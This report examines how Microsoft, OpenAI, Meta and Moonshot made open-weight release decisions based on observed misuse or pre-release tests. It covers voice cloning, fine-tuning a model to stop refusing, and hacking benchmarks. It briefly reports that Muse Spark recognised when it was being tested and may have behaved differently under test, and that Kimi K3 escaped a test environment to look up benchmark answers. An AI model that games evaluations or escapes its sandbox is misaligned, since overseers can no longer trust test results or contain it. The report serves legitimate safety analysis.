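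## Microsoft's VibeVoice: a speech model withdrawn after misuse and a limited successor

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open-weight model that reads scripts aloud and can imitate a voice from a recorded sample. Within eleven days it had taken down the code and the larger of the model's two versions, saying it had found people misusing them. Runway, by contrast, cited only routine maintenance when it deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model that speaks only in voices Microsoft supplies.

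### How VibeVoice imitates a voice

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VibeVoice Technical Report*, describe a model for podcasts and audiobooks that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. The user provides a script, marked to show who speaks each line, and a sample of each speaker's voice. The model then works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses each voice sample into a series of numbers that captures how the speaker sounds.
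2. A language model processes these numbers together with the script. Microsoft used versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.
3. A smaller component uses the language model's output to turn random noise into numbers describing the next fraction of a second of speech.
4. A decoder turns those numbers into sound.

Heavy compression makes the long recordings possible. VibeVoice needs only 7.5 steps for each second of speech, so 90 minutes takes 40,500 steps. The script adds roughly 20,000 tokens, and the total just fits within the language model's limit of 65,536. Encodec, a popular older method, uses 600 tokens a second and would need more than three million for the speech alone.

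Peng and colleagues asked 24 people to rate eight long conversations produced by each of six systems. The 7-billion-parameter version of VibeVoice came first, scoring 3.71 for realism compared with 3.55 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a small lead given how widely the ratings varied.

Another measure, voice similarity, matters more for impersonation. A separate program compared each generated voice with the original sample and gave closer matches higher scores. In long conversations, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.692 and the 1.5-billion version 0.548. On short English sentences, however, the smaller version scored 0.689. The two tests used different material, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller model's weakness may be mostly in long recordings, and a fraudulent voice message can be very short.

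Microsoft knew about the danger when it released the model. Peng and colleagues warned that people could use convincing fake audio for impersonation, fraud and disinformation. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* reported at the time that each audio file included a spoken notice that AI had made it and a digital watermark, a hidden signal for tracing the file to VibeVoice. The original model card, which survives in *VibeVoice*, a re-upload of the larger version, prohibited cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, presenting generated audio as genuine, and live deepfakes on phone or video calls. These precautions came before the reported misuse, so they were not a response to it.

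### The September notice

The larger version's weights came out on 26 August, a day after the launch, according to a timeline kept by vibevoice-community (2025), a volunteer group that maintains a copy of the project. The group made its backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had removed its page on the code-sharing site GitHub. A thread titled "The github repo is deleted" on the model's Hugging Face page drew 30 replies, and another user asked where the larger model had gone.

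Microsoft restored the GitHub page on 5 September, without the code. It wrote in a notice there that it had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and, citing its commitment to responsible AI, had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". The notice is preserved in a copy of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) from that December.

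Microsoft did not describe the misuse in the notice, say how many cases there were or explain how it had found them, and it has published no fuller account. The phrase "inconsistent with the stated intent" does little to narrow down the misuse, because Microsoft had intended VibeVoice only for research. Narrating a commercial audiobook would have gone beyond that intent, and so would imitating a customer's voice to get into a bank account. The original model card also listed background music and unsupported languages as out of scope.

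Voice cloning is still the most likely explanation for Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice. The company is unlikely to have withdrawn the model over poor French speech, and its reference to responsible use suggests something harmful. But people outside Microsoft can't tell whether it found serious fraud or a few tasteless celebrity impressions.

It is also unclear how Microsoft found the misuse. In the original model card, Microsoft mentioned logging requests in a disguised form to detect patterns of abuse, and promised to publish statistics every quarter. Such logging could have worked for an online demo on Microsoft's own servers, but not for weights running on someone else's computer. Microsoft may have seen the misuse in its logs or in recordings that people posted online.

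Microsoft later changed the notice on its GitHub page. By May 2026 the notice, still dated 5 September 2025, said that the company had "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository" (TTS stands for text-to-speech). The new wording may only reflect that Microsoft had by then added other models to the repository and could no longer call the repository disabled. But the revision also dropped the condition for bringing the code back. In May 2026 a copy of Microsoft's project website still had the older wording.

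Microsoft could never have met the original condition while other people had the weights.

### What Microsoft withdrew

The notice was about code, but Microsoft also removed the larger model's weights. It treated the parts of VibeVoice differently:

| Part | What Microsoft did | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for generating speech | Removed it from GitHub | Volunteers host a copy |
| 7-billion-parameter weights ("Large") | Removed them | Others host copies |
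| 1.5-billion-parameter weights | Kept or restored them | Available from Microsoft in August |
| Online demonstration of the 1.5-billion version | Disabled it | Still disabled in May |

According to the volunteers' timeline, Microsoft removed the "models", in the plural, on or before 4 September. If that included the smaller model, the removal was temporary. *VibeVoice-1.5B*, the smaller model's official page on Hugging Face, offered the weights in August 2026, and the files had not changed since Microsoft first uploaded them. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation from September 2026, lists the larger model as "Disabled".

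Microsoft did not explain why it treated the two versions differently. The larger one imitated voices better in long conversations, so removing it first makes some sense. But both can copy a voice from a sample, so if voice cloning was the problem, it is odd that Microsoft left the smaller one available. Perhaps it thought the weights would be of little use without the code needed to run them.

Other people already had copies of that software. The volunteers kept the original code working and added fine-tuning tools, which Microsoft had not released. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, another copy of the models and code, traces its larger model to an upload made on 4 September. AEmotion Studio dates Microsoft's removal to the following day, while the volunteers put it on or before the 4th. Either way, the upload was made within about a day of the removal.

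Microsoft had also permitted these copies by releasing VibeVoice under the MIT License, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the material. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B*, a copy taken from the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope, cites the licence as permission and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. Microsoft would probably have struggled to win such a complaint. Microsoft wrote in the model card that the release was not "licensed" for impersonation, but the MIT License lists no forbidden uses, so Microsoft probably could not have enforced the card's restrictions through the licence.

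The withdrawal may have put off casual users in September 2025, but by August 2026 a group called vibevoice was offering the larger model in a form compatible with Transformers, a widely used software library for running AI models. This version could still clone voices.

### A successor with fixed voices

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters. It begins speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text, so a chatbot could use it to talk to someone. It handles only one speaker and produces about ten minutes of speech at a time.

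Users of the first VibeVoice could supply a sample of any voice, but Realtime users choose from voices that Microsoft has already converted into the numerical form the model uses. Microsoft wrote on its GitHub page that it provided the voices in this form "to mitigate deepfake risks" and to reduce the delay before the first sound. People who wanted other voices had to contact the team. That December, Microsoft added voices in nine more languages and several English styles, and AEmotion Studio later counted a total of 25.

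The restriction works because Microsoft left out the encoder, which users would need to turn a recording of someone's voice into numbers the model accepts as a voice. Microsoft said in Realtime's model card that it had removed the encoder so that users could not create voices on their own. The decoder is still included because the model needs it to produce sound. The volunteers who maintain the older code confirmed that voice cloning did not work with the new model.

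Microsoft could probably have released Realtime with voice cloning. The model card reports two tests of how closely a model matches the voice in a sample. On one, Realtime scored 0.695, compared with 0.643 for VALL-E 2, another speech model. Microsoft presumably ran these tests with the encoder attached, so the public version lacks an ability the company had working internally.

Asking users to contact the team gave Microsoft some of the control that comes with hosted access. It could find out who wanted a voice and whether the speaker had agreed, and it could refuse the request. Microsoft did not publish its criteria. It also could not stop people from sharing a voice file once it had sent it to them.

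Realtime also leaves several kinds of misuse possible:

- A fraudster pretending to be an unnamed bank employee doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular, and a stock voice can read out false news just as well as a cloned one.
- Its speed makes Realtime more suitable than the first VibeVoice for automated phone calls, including fraudulent ones.
- A skilled developer could try to restore the missing ability. Microsoft's new model card prohibits interfering with the safeguards, a rule that the original card did not contain.
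- Anyone who wants to clone a voice can use one of the older VibeVoice models instead.

Realtime kept the spoken notice and the watermark. These can help a listener or a website identify generated speech, but they are of limited use during a phone call, because the listener cannot easily check a watermark and a fraudster has a strong incentive to remove the spoken notice.

A July 2026 copy of Microsoft's collection on Hugging Face showed 649,000 downloads for Realtime and 35,100 for the older 1.5-billion-parameter version. These figures are weak evidence that people were abandoning the older model for the safer one. Realtime is also smaller and faster, which is reason enough for many developers to choose it, and someone intent on impersonation would have no reason to switch. The figures also leave out copies of the older models that other people host.

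### Did the misuse change the successor?

Microsoft explicitly connected the withdrawal to the misuse. It also said it had limited the voices in Realtime partly because of deepfakes. It did not connect the two decisions, although the Realtime announcement and the September notice appeared one above the other on the same GitHub page. The link between the observed misuse and Realtime's voice limits is therefore inferred.

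Before Microsoft found any misuse, the original model card already listed a smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter streaming version as "On the way", so the misuse doesn't explain why Realtime exists. The single speaker and shorter recordings probably have more to do with making the model small and fast than with the misuse. Microsoft had not said whether the planned version would accept voice samples, so it may have decided to restrict the voices before September.

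Microsoft's other stated reason, reducing delay, is also only a partial explanation. Preparing a voice in advance reduces delay because the model does not have to process a recording before it speaks. But Microsoft could have supplied prepared voices and still included the encoder for people who wanted to add their own. In the model card, Microsoft wrote that it left the encoder out to prevent users from creating voices, and did not mention speed.

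A stronger alternative explanation is that Realtime was inherently riskier than the first VibeVoice. It responds in a third of a second, so it could let someone hold a live conversation in another person's voice, which the first model was not built to do. Microsoft had already ruled out live deepfakes in August. A cautious company might have withheld the encoder from a real-time model even if nobody had misused the earlier one.

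Still, the misuse probably contributed. Microsoft understood the risk of deepfakes in August but let users supply any voice, relying on its rules, the spoken notice and the watermark. Three months after discovering that people were ignoring its stated intent, it removed the component needed to copy a voice. This narrow change closely fits the most likely kind of misuse. However, Microsoft did not say what misuse it found, which weakens the inference. If people had been using VibeVoice in commercial products, for example, restricting voices would have been a poor response.

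Microsoft did not apply the same caution to the model it had already released. In Realtime's model card, it advised people who needed several speakers to use the other VibeVoice models, which can clone voices, and linked to the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Microsoft may have left the old weights online because everyone who wanted them could get them anyway, but that is a weak reason to recommend them.

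Microsoft's next VibeVoice release, in January 2026, turns speech into text and cannot imitate anyone, so it offers no further evidence of whether misuse changed the company's release decisions. As of May 2026, Microsoft had not released another model for generating long conversations, which would require it to decide again whether users could supply their own voice samples.

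## OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Spark: decisions based on tests before release

Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice after finding that people were misusing it, but a developer can also act earlier, on misuse it predicts. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, and in August it released the model as gpt-oss. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed. Meta's tests had suggested that Muse Spark, without safeguards, might help people make chemical or biological weapons. In October Meta published the weights of a later version.

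### OpenAI postpones its open model

When OpenAI announced the delay, it said that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning the company could not retire it the way it retires hosted models.

It is unclear how much the extra weeks changed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's main safety study of gpt-oss. According to the paper, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, finished its part before two rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out. Both came out in July, so OpenAI had probably done some of the testing by the time it announced the delay.

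### Testing a model trained for misuse

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI thought this missed the main danger, because people can fine-tune a released model to stop refusing or to get better at something harmful. So they did the fine-tuning themselves and tested the resulting models.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It played this attacker on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it planned to release, using its own training tools, which few real attackers could match. It produced one version that almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities. It then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It did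 not publish any of them.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High danger level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

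For the first question, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned versions with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below High. For the second, it used three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology results were:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
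| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The last test was new and used procedures that biologists with doctorates had carried out themselves and that were not available online. The biologists wrote out each procedure and described what happened when someone got a step wrong, and the model had to identify the mistake. This is closer to laboratory work than a textbook question is, though the model still only had to write an answer.

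In SecureBio's four tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models for misuse, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was by comparison.

OpenAI found much less improvement in hacking. It trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. It then tested the model on professional-level challenges that were not used in training. The score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In most failures, the model abandoned promising approaches, wasted time on slow commands or made mistakes with its tools, problems that had little to do with hacking knowledge.

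Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would risk detection long before then.

OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, and no model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. This was reassuring about the models' abilities in 2025, but because they all failed, the test could not show which was closest to succeeding.

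OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. It expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, but the two did about equally well. Halving that data therefore seems to have achieved little. This is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's more encouraging result for filtering, which came from removing a subject rather than reducing the number of examples.

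### From the results to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these findings "contributed to our decision to release the model".

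The second finding rests on marginal risk, the test that NTIA had recommended. Because a developer can do so little after releasing weights, OpenAI relied on this comparison more than it had for earlier models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of this argument, which is that a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear difference. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 4 points higher than the best open one. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but open models will have gained 20 points. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2019, when it compared each size of GPT-2 with the one before.

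OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release gpt-oss. Chinese companies were publishing strong open models, and developers who built on those had less reason to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI gave up relatively little business by releasing gpt-oss, because customers who wanted the stronger o3 still had to use its servers. Competition explains the release better than it explains the delay, which gave rivals more time. OpenAI may have used some of that time to improve the model in other ways, but its stated reason for the delay, to run more safety tests, is plausible.

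The tests supported a release that OpenAI already wanted to make. The visible effect of predicted misuse was a delay of a few weeks. There is no way to know whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release if the fine-tuned versions had reached High.

### Meta keeps Muse Spark closed

On 30 July 2025, while OpenAI was preparing its release, Zuckerberg published a letter about "superintelligence", AI more capable than people. He warned that it would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025), but he did not say that Meta would stop publishing weights.

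Meta was also rebuilding its AI business. In June it had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. *Life After Llama*, an article on the change of strategy, reports that the reorganisation followed accusations that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark tests.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, on 8 April 2026. It used the model in its own assistant, Meta AI, and offered a few partners a private preview through an API. This made Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than rivals' paid models, according to Fortune (2026), although Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

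Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, says that without safeguards the model probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark did well enough on the tests that Meta was "unable to rule out the possibility" that it could help someone build a weapon, though Meta had not shown that it could. Meta rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower.

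Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable. It trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, and the deployed system responded safely to 98% of the requests in BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. Meta also set up systems to detect people who repeatedly sought dangerous help and to monitor suspicious users over longer periods. These detection and monitoring systems would not work for a model released with open weights.

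### Meta's release thresholds

Meta had revised the rules for such decisions on 7 April, the day before it launched Muse Spark. In both versions of its framework it sorts models into three risk levels, but it changed what happens at each:

| Level | Meaning in the 2026 version | Rule in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release | Deploy |
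| High | Could substantially contribute if deployed | Do not release | Deploy with safeguards |
| Critical | Dangerous even to develop further, or uniquely enables a catastrophe and cannot be made safe in the planned use | Stop | Develop with safeguards |

A model now reaches the high level more easily, since Meta asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe instead of whether it would "uniquely enable" one. But a high rating no longer comes with the instruction "Do not release", and Meta can deploy the model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The old rule may have allowed something similar, because Meta could add safeguards and test the model again. Still, Meta revised its thresholds the day before launching a model that crosses one of them, which raises the suspicion that it fitted the rules to the model. A more charitable explanation is that Meta found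 gaps in its rules while preparing the launch.

These ratings depend on how Meta plans to release a model. For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who try to trick it into answering. For open weights, Meta also considers attackers who retrain the model. To estimate how capable they could make it, Meta promises to train the model in dangerous subjects itself. OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss.

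Under these rules, Meta could not have published Muse Spark's weights in April without safeguards that still worked after someone fine-tuned the model, because it had relied partly on monitoring users to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is the best evidence that Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons, but it is incomplete because Meta has not shown that, before seeing the test results, it intended to publish the weights.

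The same report contains some evidence for releasing Muse Spark's weights. Meta tested how well models, including three unnamed open ones, helped with the steps that usually stop an attacker. The strongest open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, and Muse Spark scored 50.0. They tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. By the reasoning OpenAI used for gpt-oss, releasing the weights might have added little biological risk, though it could have increased chemical risk.

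### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Meta began publishing weights again in August:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Meta made Muse Glimmer by training a small model to imitate Muse Spark. According to its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Glimmer was too weak to fall under Meta's framework. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated its risk moderate or lower. It tested Glimmer directly on chemistry and biology, but inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control because Muse Spark, a stronger model, had received the same ratings.

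The card also gives scores for Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July. All six of the tests it lists for Kimi K3 also appear in Meta's April report on Muse Spark, so it is possible to compare the three models (scores in per cent):

| Test | Muse Spark, closed | Muse Glimmer, open | Kimi K3, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 54.4 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
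| Human pathogens | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | 87.3 | 80.2 | 81.9 |
| Weapons-related biology | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Weapons-related chemistry | 85.6 | 75.2 | 84.2 |

Glimmer was clearly weaker than models people could already download, but Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark on three of the six tests and came close on two others. Meta published the two sets of results months apart and may have run the tests differently, so small gaps mean little. By the summer, though, Muse Spark's biological knowledge no longer stood out compared with that of open models, which weakened the case for withholding it.

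Muse Spark Open is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta gave it additional safety training to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system ...", according to the model card, which Lambert quotes. Lambert thinks Meta simply retrained version 1.2 for safety, lowering its score by one point on an index of general ability. Meta advised businesses to add their own safeguards.

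According to Lambert, the licence also requires users to accept a policy on permitted uses, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. He expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

As with other open models, fine-tuning could undo the extra training, and Meta promoted tools for customising the weights. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on what the model could do after an attacker retrained it.

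Meta said that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that a full evaluation report would follow. It did not explain in the announcement how it had moved from "high risk" before safeguards in April to an acceptable open release in October. Better refusals, further testing, or the arrival of stronger open models may have contributed. Meta had also renamed its framework by then, so the thresholds may not have been exactly the same as in April.

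### Earlier misuse in the safety documents

If misuse of earlier open models had influenced these releases, the companies could have mentioned it when explaining their tests. Wallace and colleagues mention real misuse only briefly. They cite reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages and software exploits, and they note that people had published "uncensored" versions of several open models.

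Those uncensored models affected the design of OpenAI's study because they showed that people remove refusals from open weights. However, making such a model is not necessarily misuse. The search company Perplexity made one of the examples to remove Chinese political censorship from DeepSeek R1. OpenAI used what people had done with other companies' models to decide what to test, then based its release decision on its own results.

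Meta names no misuse of Llama in its April framework. It says that "serious incidents, and near misses" can help it identify new dangers, but gives no example from its own models. ChatBIT, the Chinese military assistant built on Llama, would not clearly have counted as such an incident, because the framework does not cover ordinary military work. Neither Muse Glimmer's card nor the announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions earlier misuse. There is no stated link between misuse of Llama and these release decisions, and little basis for inferring one.

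### Safety and business at Meta

Wang did give safety as one reason for keeping models closed. Kitson reports him saying that security and performance are the reasons Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology. But he said this in October, six months after the Muse Spark launch, and was describing Meta's general practice. "Performance" could also cover several business reasons.

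Meta had more to lose financially by giving away its best models than it had when it released Llama. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that publishing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue because, unlike its rivals, Meta did not depend on selling access to models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* cites this claim and notes that closed models give companies more control over how they make money from them. By October 2026, however, Meta was offering developers access to its models through its own API.

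The pattern of releases fits this explanation well. In September, Constantin (2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. In October, three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of the older version 1.2. Fried (2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*) presented Wonder as part of a new family meant to compete with the leading models. Constantin (2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*) noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish Wonder's weights. Within days, Kitson reported that Meta wanted to keep the model proprietary.

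A cautious company would also keep its strongest model closed and publish weaker ones, so we can't tell from this pattern alone which of the two motives is behind it. Stronger evidence would be Meta withholding the weights of a leading model that its tests had rated safe to publish. Zuckerberg has also suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which is hard to reconcile with keeping Wonder closed.

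European law is a weaker explanation. Kitson points out that the AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risks. Muse Glimmer, a small model under a standard open licence, might qualify for this exemption. Muse Spark Open is much larger and its licence has restrictions, so Meta had less reason to expect an exemption for it.

Safety tests probably affected how Meta released Muse Spark and its open successor. Business reasons probably mattered at least as much in deciding which models it was willing to open.

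### Acting on tests or waiting for misuse

Özcan and colleagues argued against waiting for proof of harm, and their argument applies most strongly to weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Tests also give a developer something to measure. OpenAI could not be sure how much misuse of GPT-2 it had missed, but it could at least compare the same abilities in several models before deciding whether to release gpt-oss.

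The scores are hard to interpret. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check, over many days, whether it rains on about 70% of them. A developer that rates a model "high risk" for biological weapons has no such record, and compiling one would mean releasing high-risk models and seeing whether people used them to build weapons.

The tests could overstate the risk. Meta gave Muse Spark a high risk rating because it could not rule out a danger, and most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous work. Someone who can answer those questions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to do that work.

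Tests before release could also be too reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that attackers might do better with more data or more sophisticated tools. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had seen before. Test results could be misleading if a model behaves differently when tested. Meta found signs of this in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of the three measured dangerous abilities.

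The thresholds involve a good deal of judgement. Meta's example of an acceptable result on BioTIER is a model that gives safe answers to at least 80% of ordinary dangerous requests and at least 40% of those that use tricks to get past refusals. A model could meet the second standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests that use tricks. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models, but it offers no evidence that real harm becomes unlikely at 40%.

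These tests also don't cover most recorded misuse. A model could pass every test for biological weapons and still be very useful for harassment or small-scale fraud.

Developers can partly check their test results by hosting a model before publishing its weights. Muse Spark 1.2 came out before version 1.3, which was released in early September, so Meta had at least six weeks to watch how people used 1.2 before opening the weights. In its April framework, Meta promised that its safety reports would include evidence of risks seen in earlier deployments. The report on Muse Spark Open could therefore compare the test results with what people tried to do. That comparison would still miss attackers who avoided Meta's servers because they knew Meta could see their requests.

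## Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking data removed before release

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to its open-weight model Kimi K3, and said it had removed hacking material from the new model's training. It also trained a version with that material left in for comparison. On Moonshot's own test of writing software exploits, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, the unfiltered version 90.5%, and K3 33.3%. Moonshot wanted to limit what people might do with the new model, but the published accounts of its decision include no mention of anyone misusing K3.

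### Kimi K3 and the July tests

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley at how fast China was catching up. At first people could use K3 only on Moonshot's servers, but the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

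In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI listed three limitations. K3 could become unstable if other software failed to pass its earlier reasoning back to it, it sometimes made unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and it was less pleasant to use than the best American models. The company did not mention misuse or the risk of hacking.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looked at that risk before the weights came out. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into an attack and gets credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking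 in June.

K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, and K3 started with access to it. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting any of this.

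Moonshot went ahead with the release, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The security company Irregular also tested the model. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable in long hacking sessions than the open models Irregular had tested before, although K3's research into software flaws did not produce a proven attack. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

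These findings gave Moonshot reasons to worry about K3's abilities, but none of them is observed misuse. The testers asked K3 to attack their own systems, and the August escape was a fault in the model's behaviour.

### What Moonshot removed and what it kept

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and again offered it on its own servers first. It released the weights on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on Hugging Face. The twelve days of hosted access gave Moonshot a little time to see how people used the model, though it had already promised a date for the weights.

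Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer teaches a model to do particular kinds of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over K3 to reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

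Kimi K3.1 Pro got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot added post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of the company's response. Moonshot traced the ability to security material scattered through its general mid-training data (mid-training is the stage between initial training and post-training) and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

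Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is a little generous, because the exercises included security tasks, but the ability plainly also owed a lot to ordinary programming. Moonshot had seen this overlap between programming and hacking in July, when it ran OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol on one of its in-house coding tests and 10% of the tasks triggered OpenAI's hacking safeguard.

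The overlap limits what a filter can do. A developer can delete an article on attacking the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but programmers and attackers both need to know how the kernel manages memory. Casper and colleagues found that filtering holds up best when a developer removes a whole domain. Moonshot removed one part of a domain and kept the rest, much as Stability AI removed nudity but kept pictures of people.

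Moonshot also started from a finished model, K3, which probably retained whatever it had learned about hacking. The filter could therefore mainly limit what the model learned during the extra training.

### A sixth of the gain

Moonshot's test covers one stage of an attack. The model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint. The targets include the Linux kernel and Node.js (software that runs many web services), and their usual protections are switched on. The model has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

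This is useful to measure because people often take weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and a model that quickly turns the announcement into a working exploit leaves them less time to do so.

Constantin reports scores for K3, the two versions of K3.1 Pro, and V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column converts each score to the equivalent number of tasks out of 21.

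| Model | Weights public? | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | Yes | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | No | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the filter, the score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. The filter removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so the released model scored 47.7 points higher than K3.

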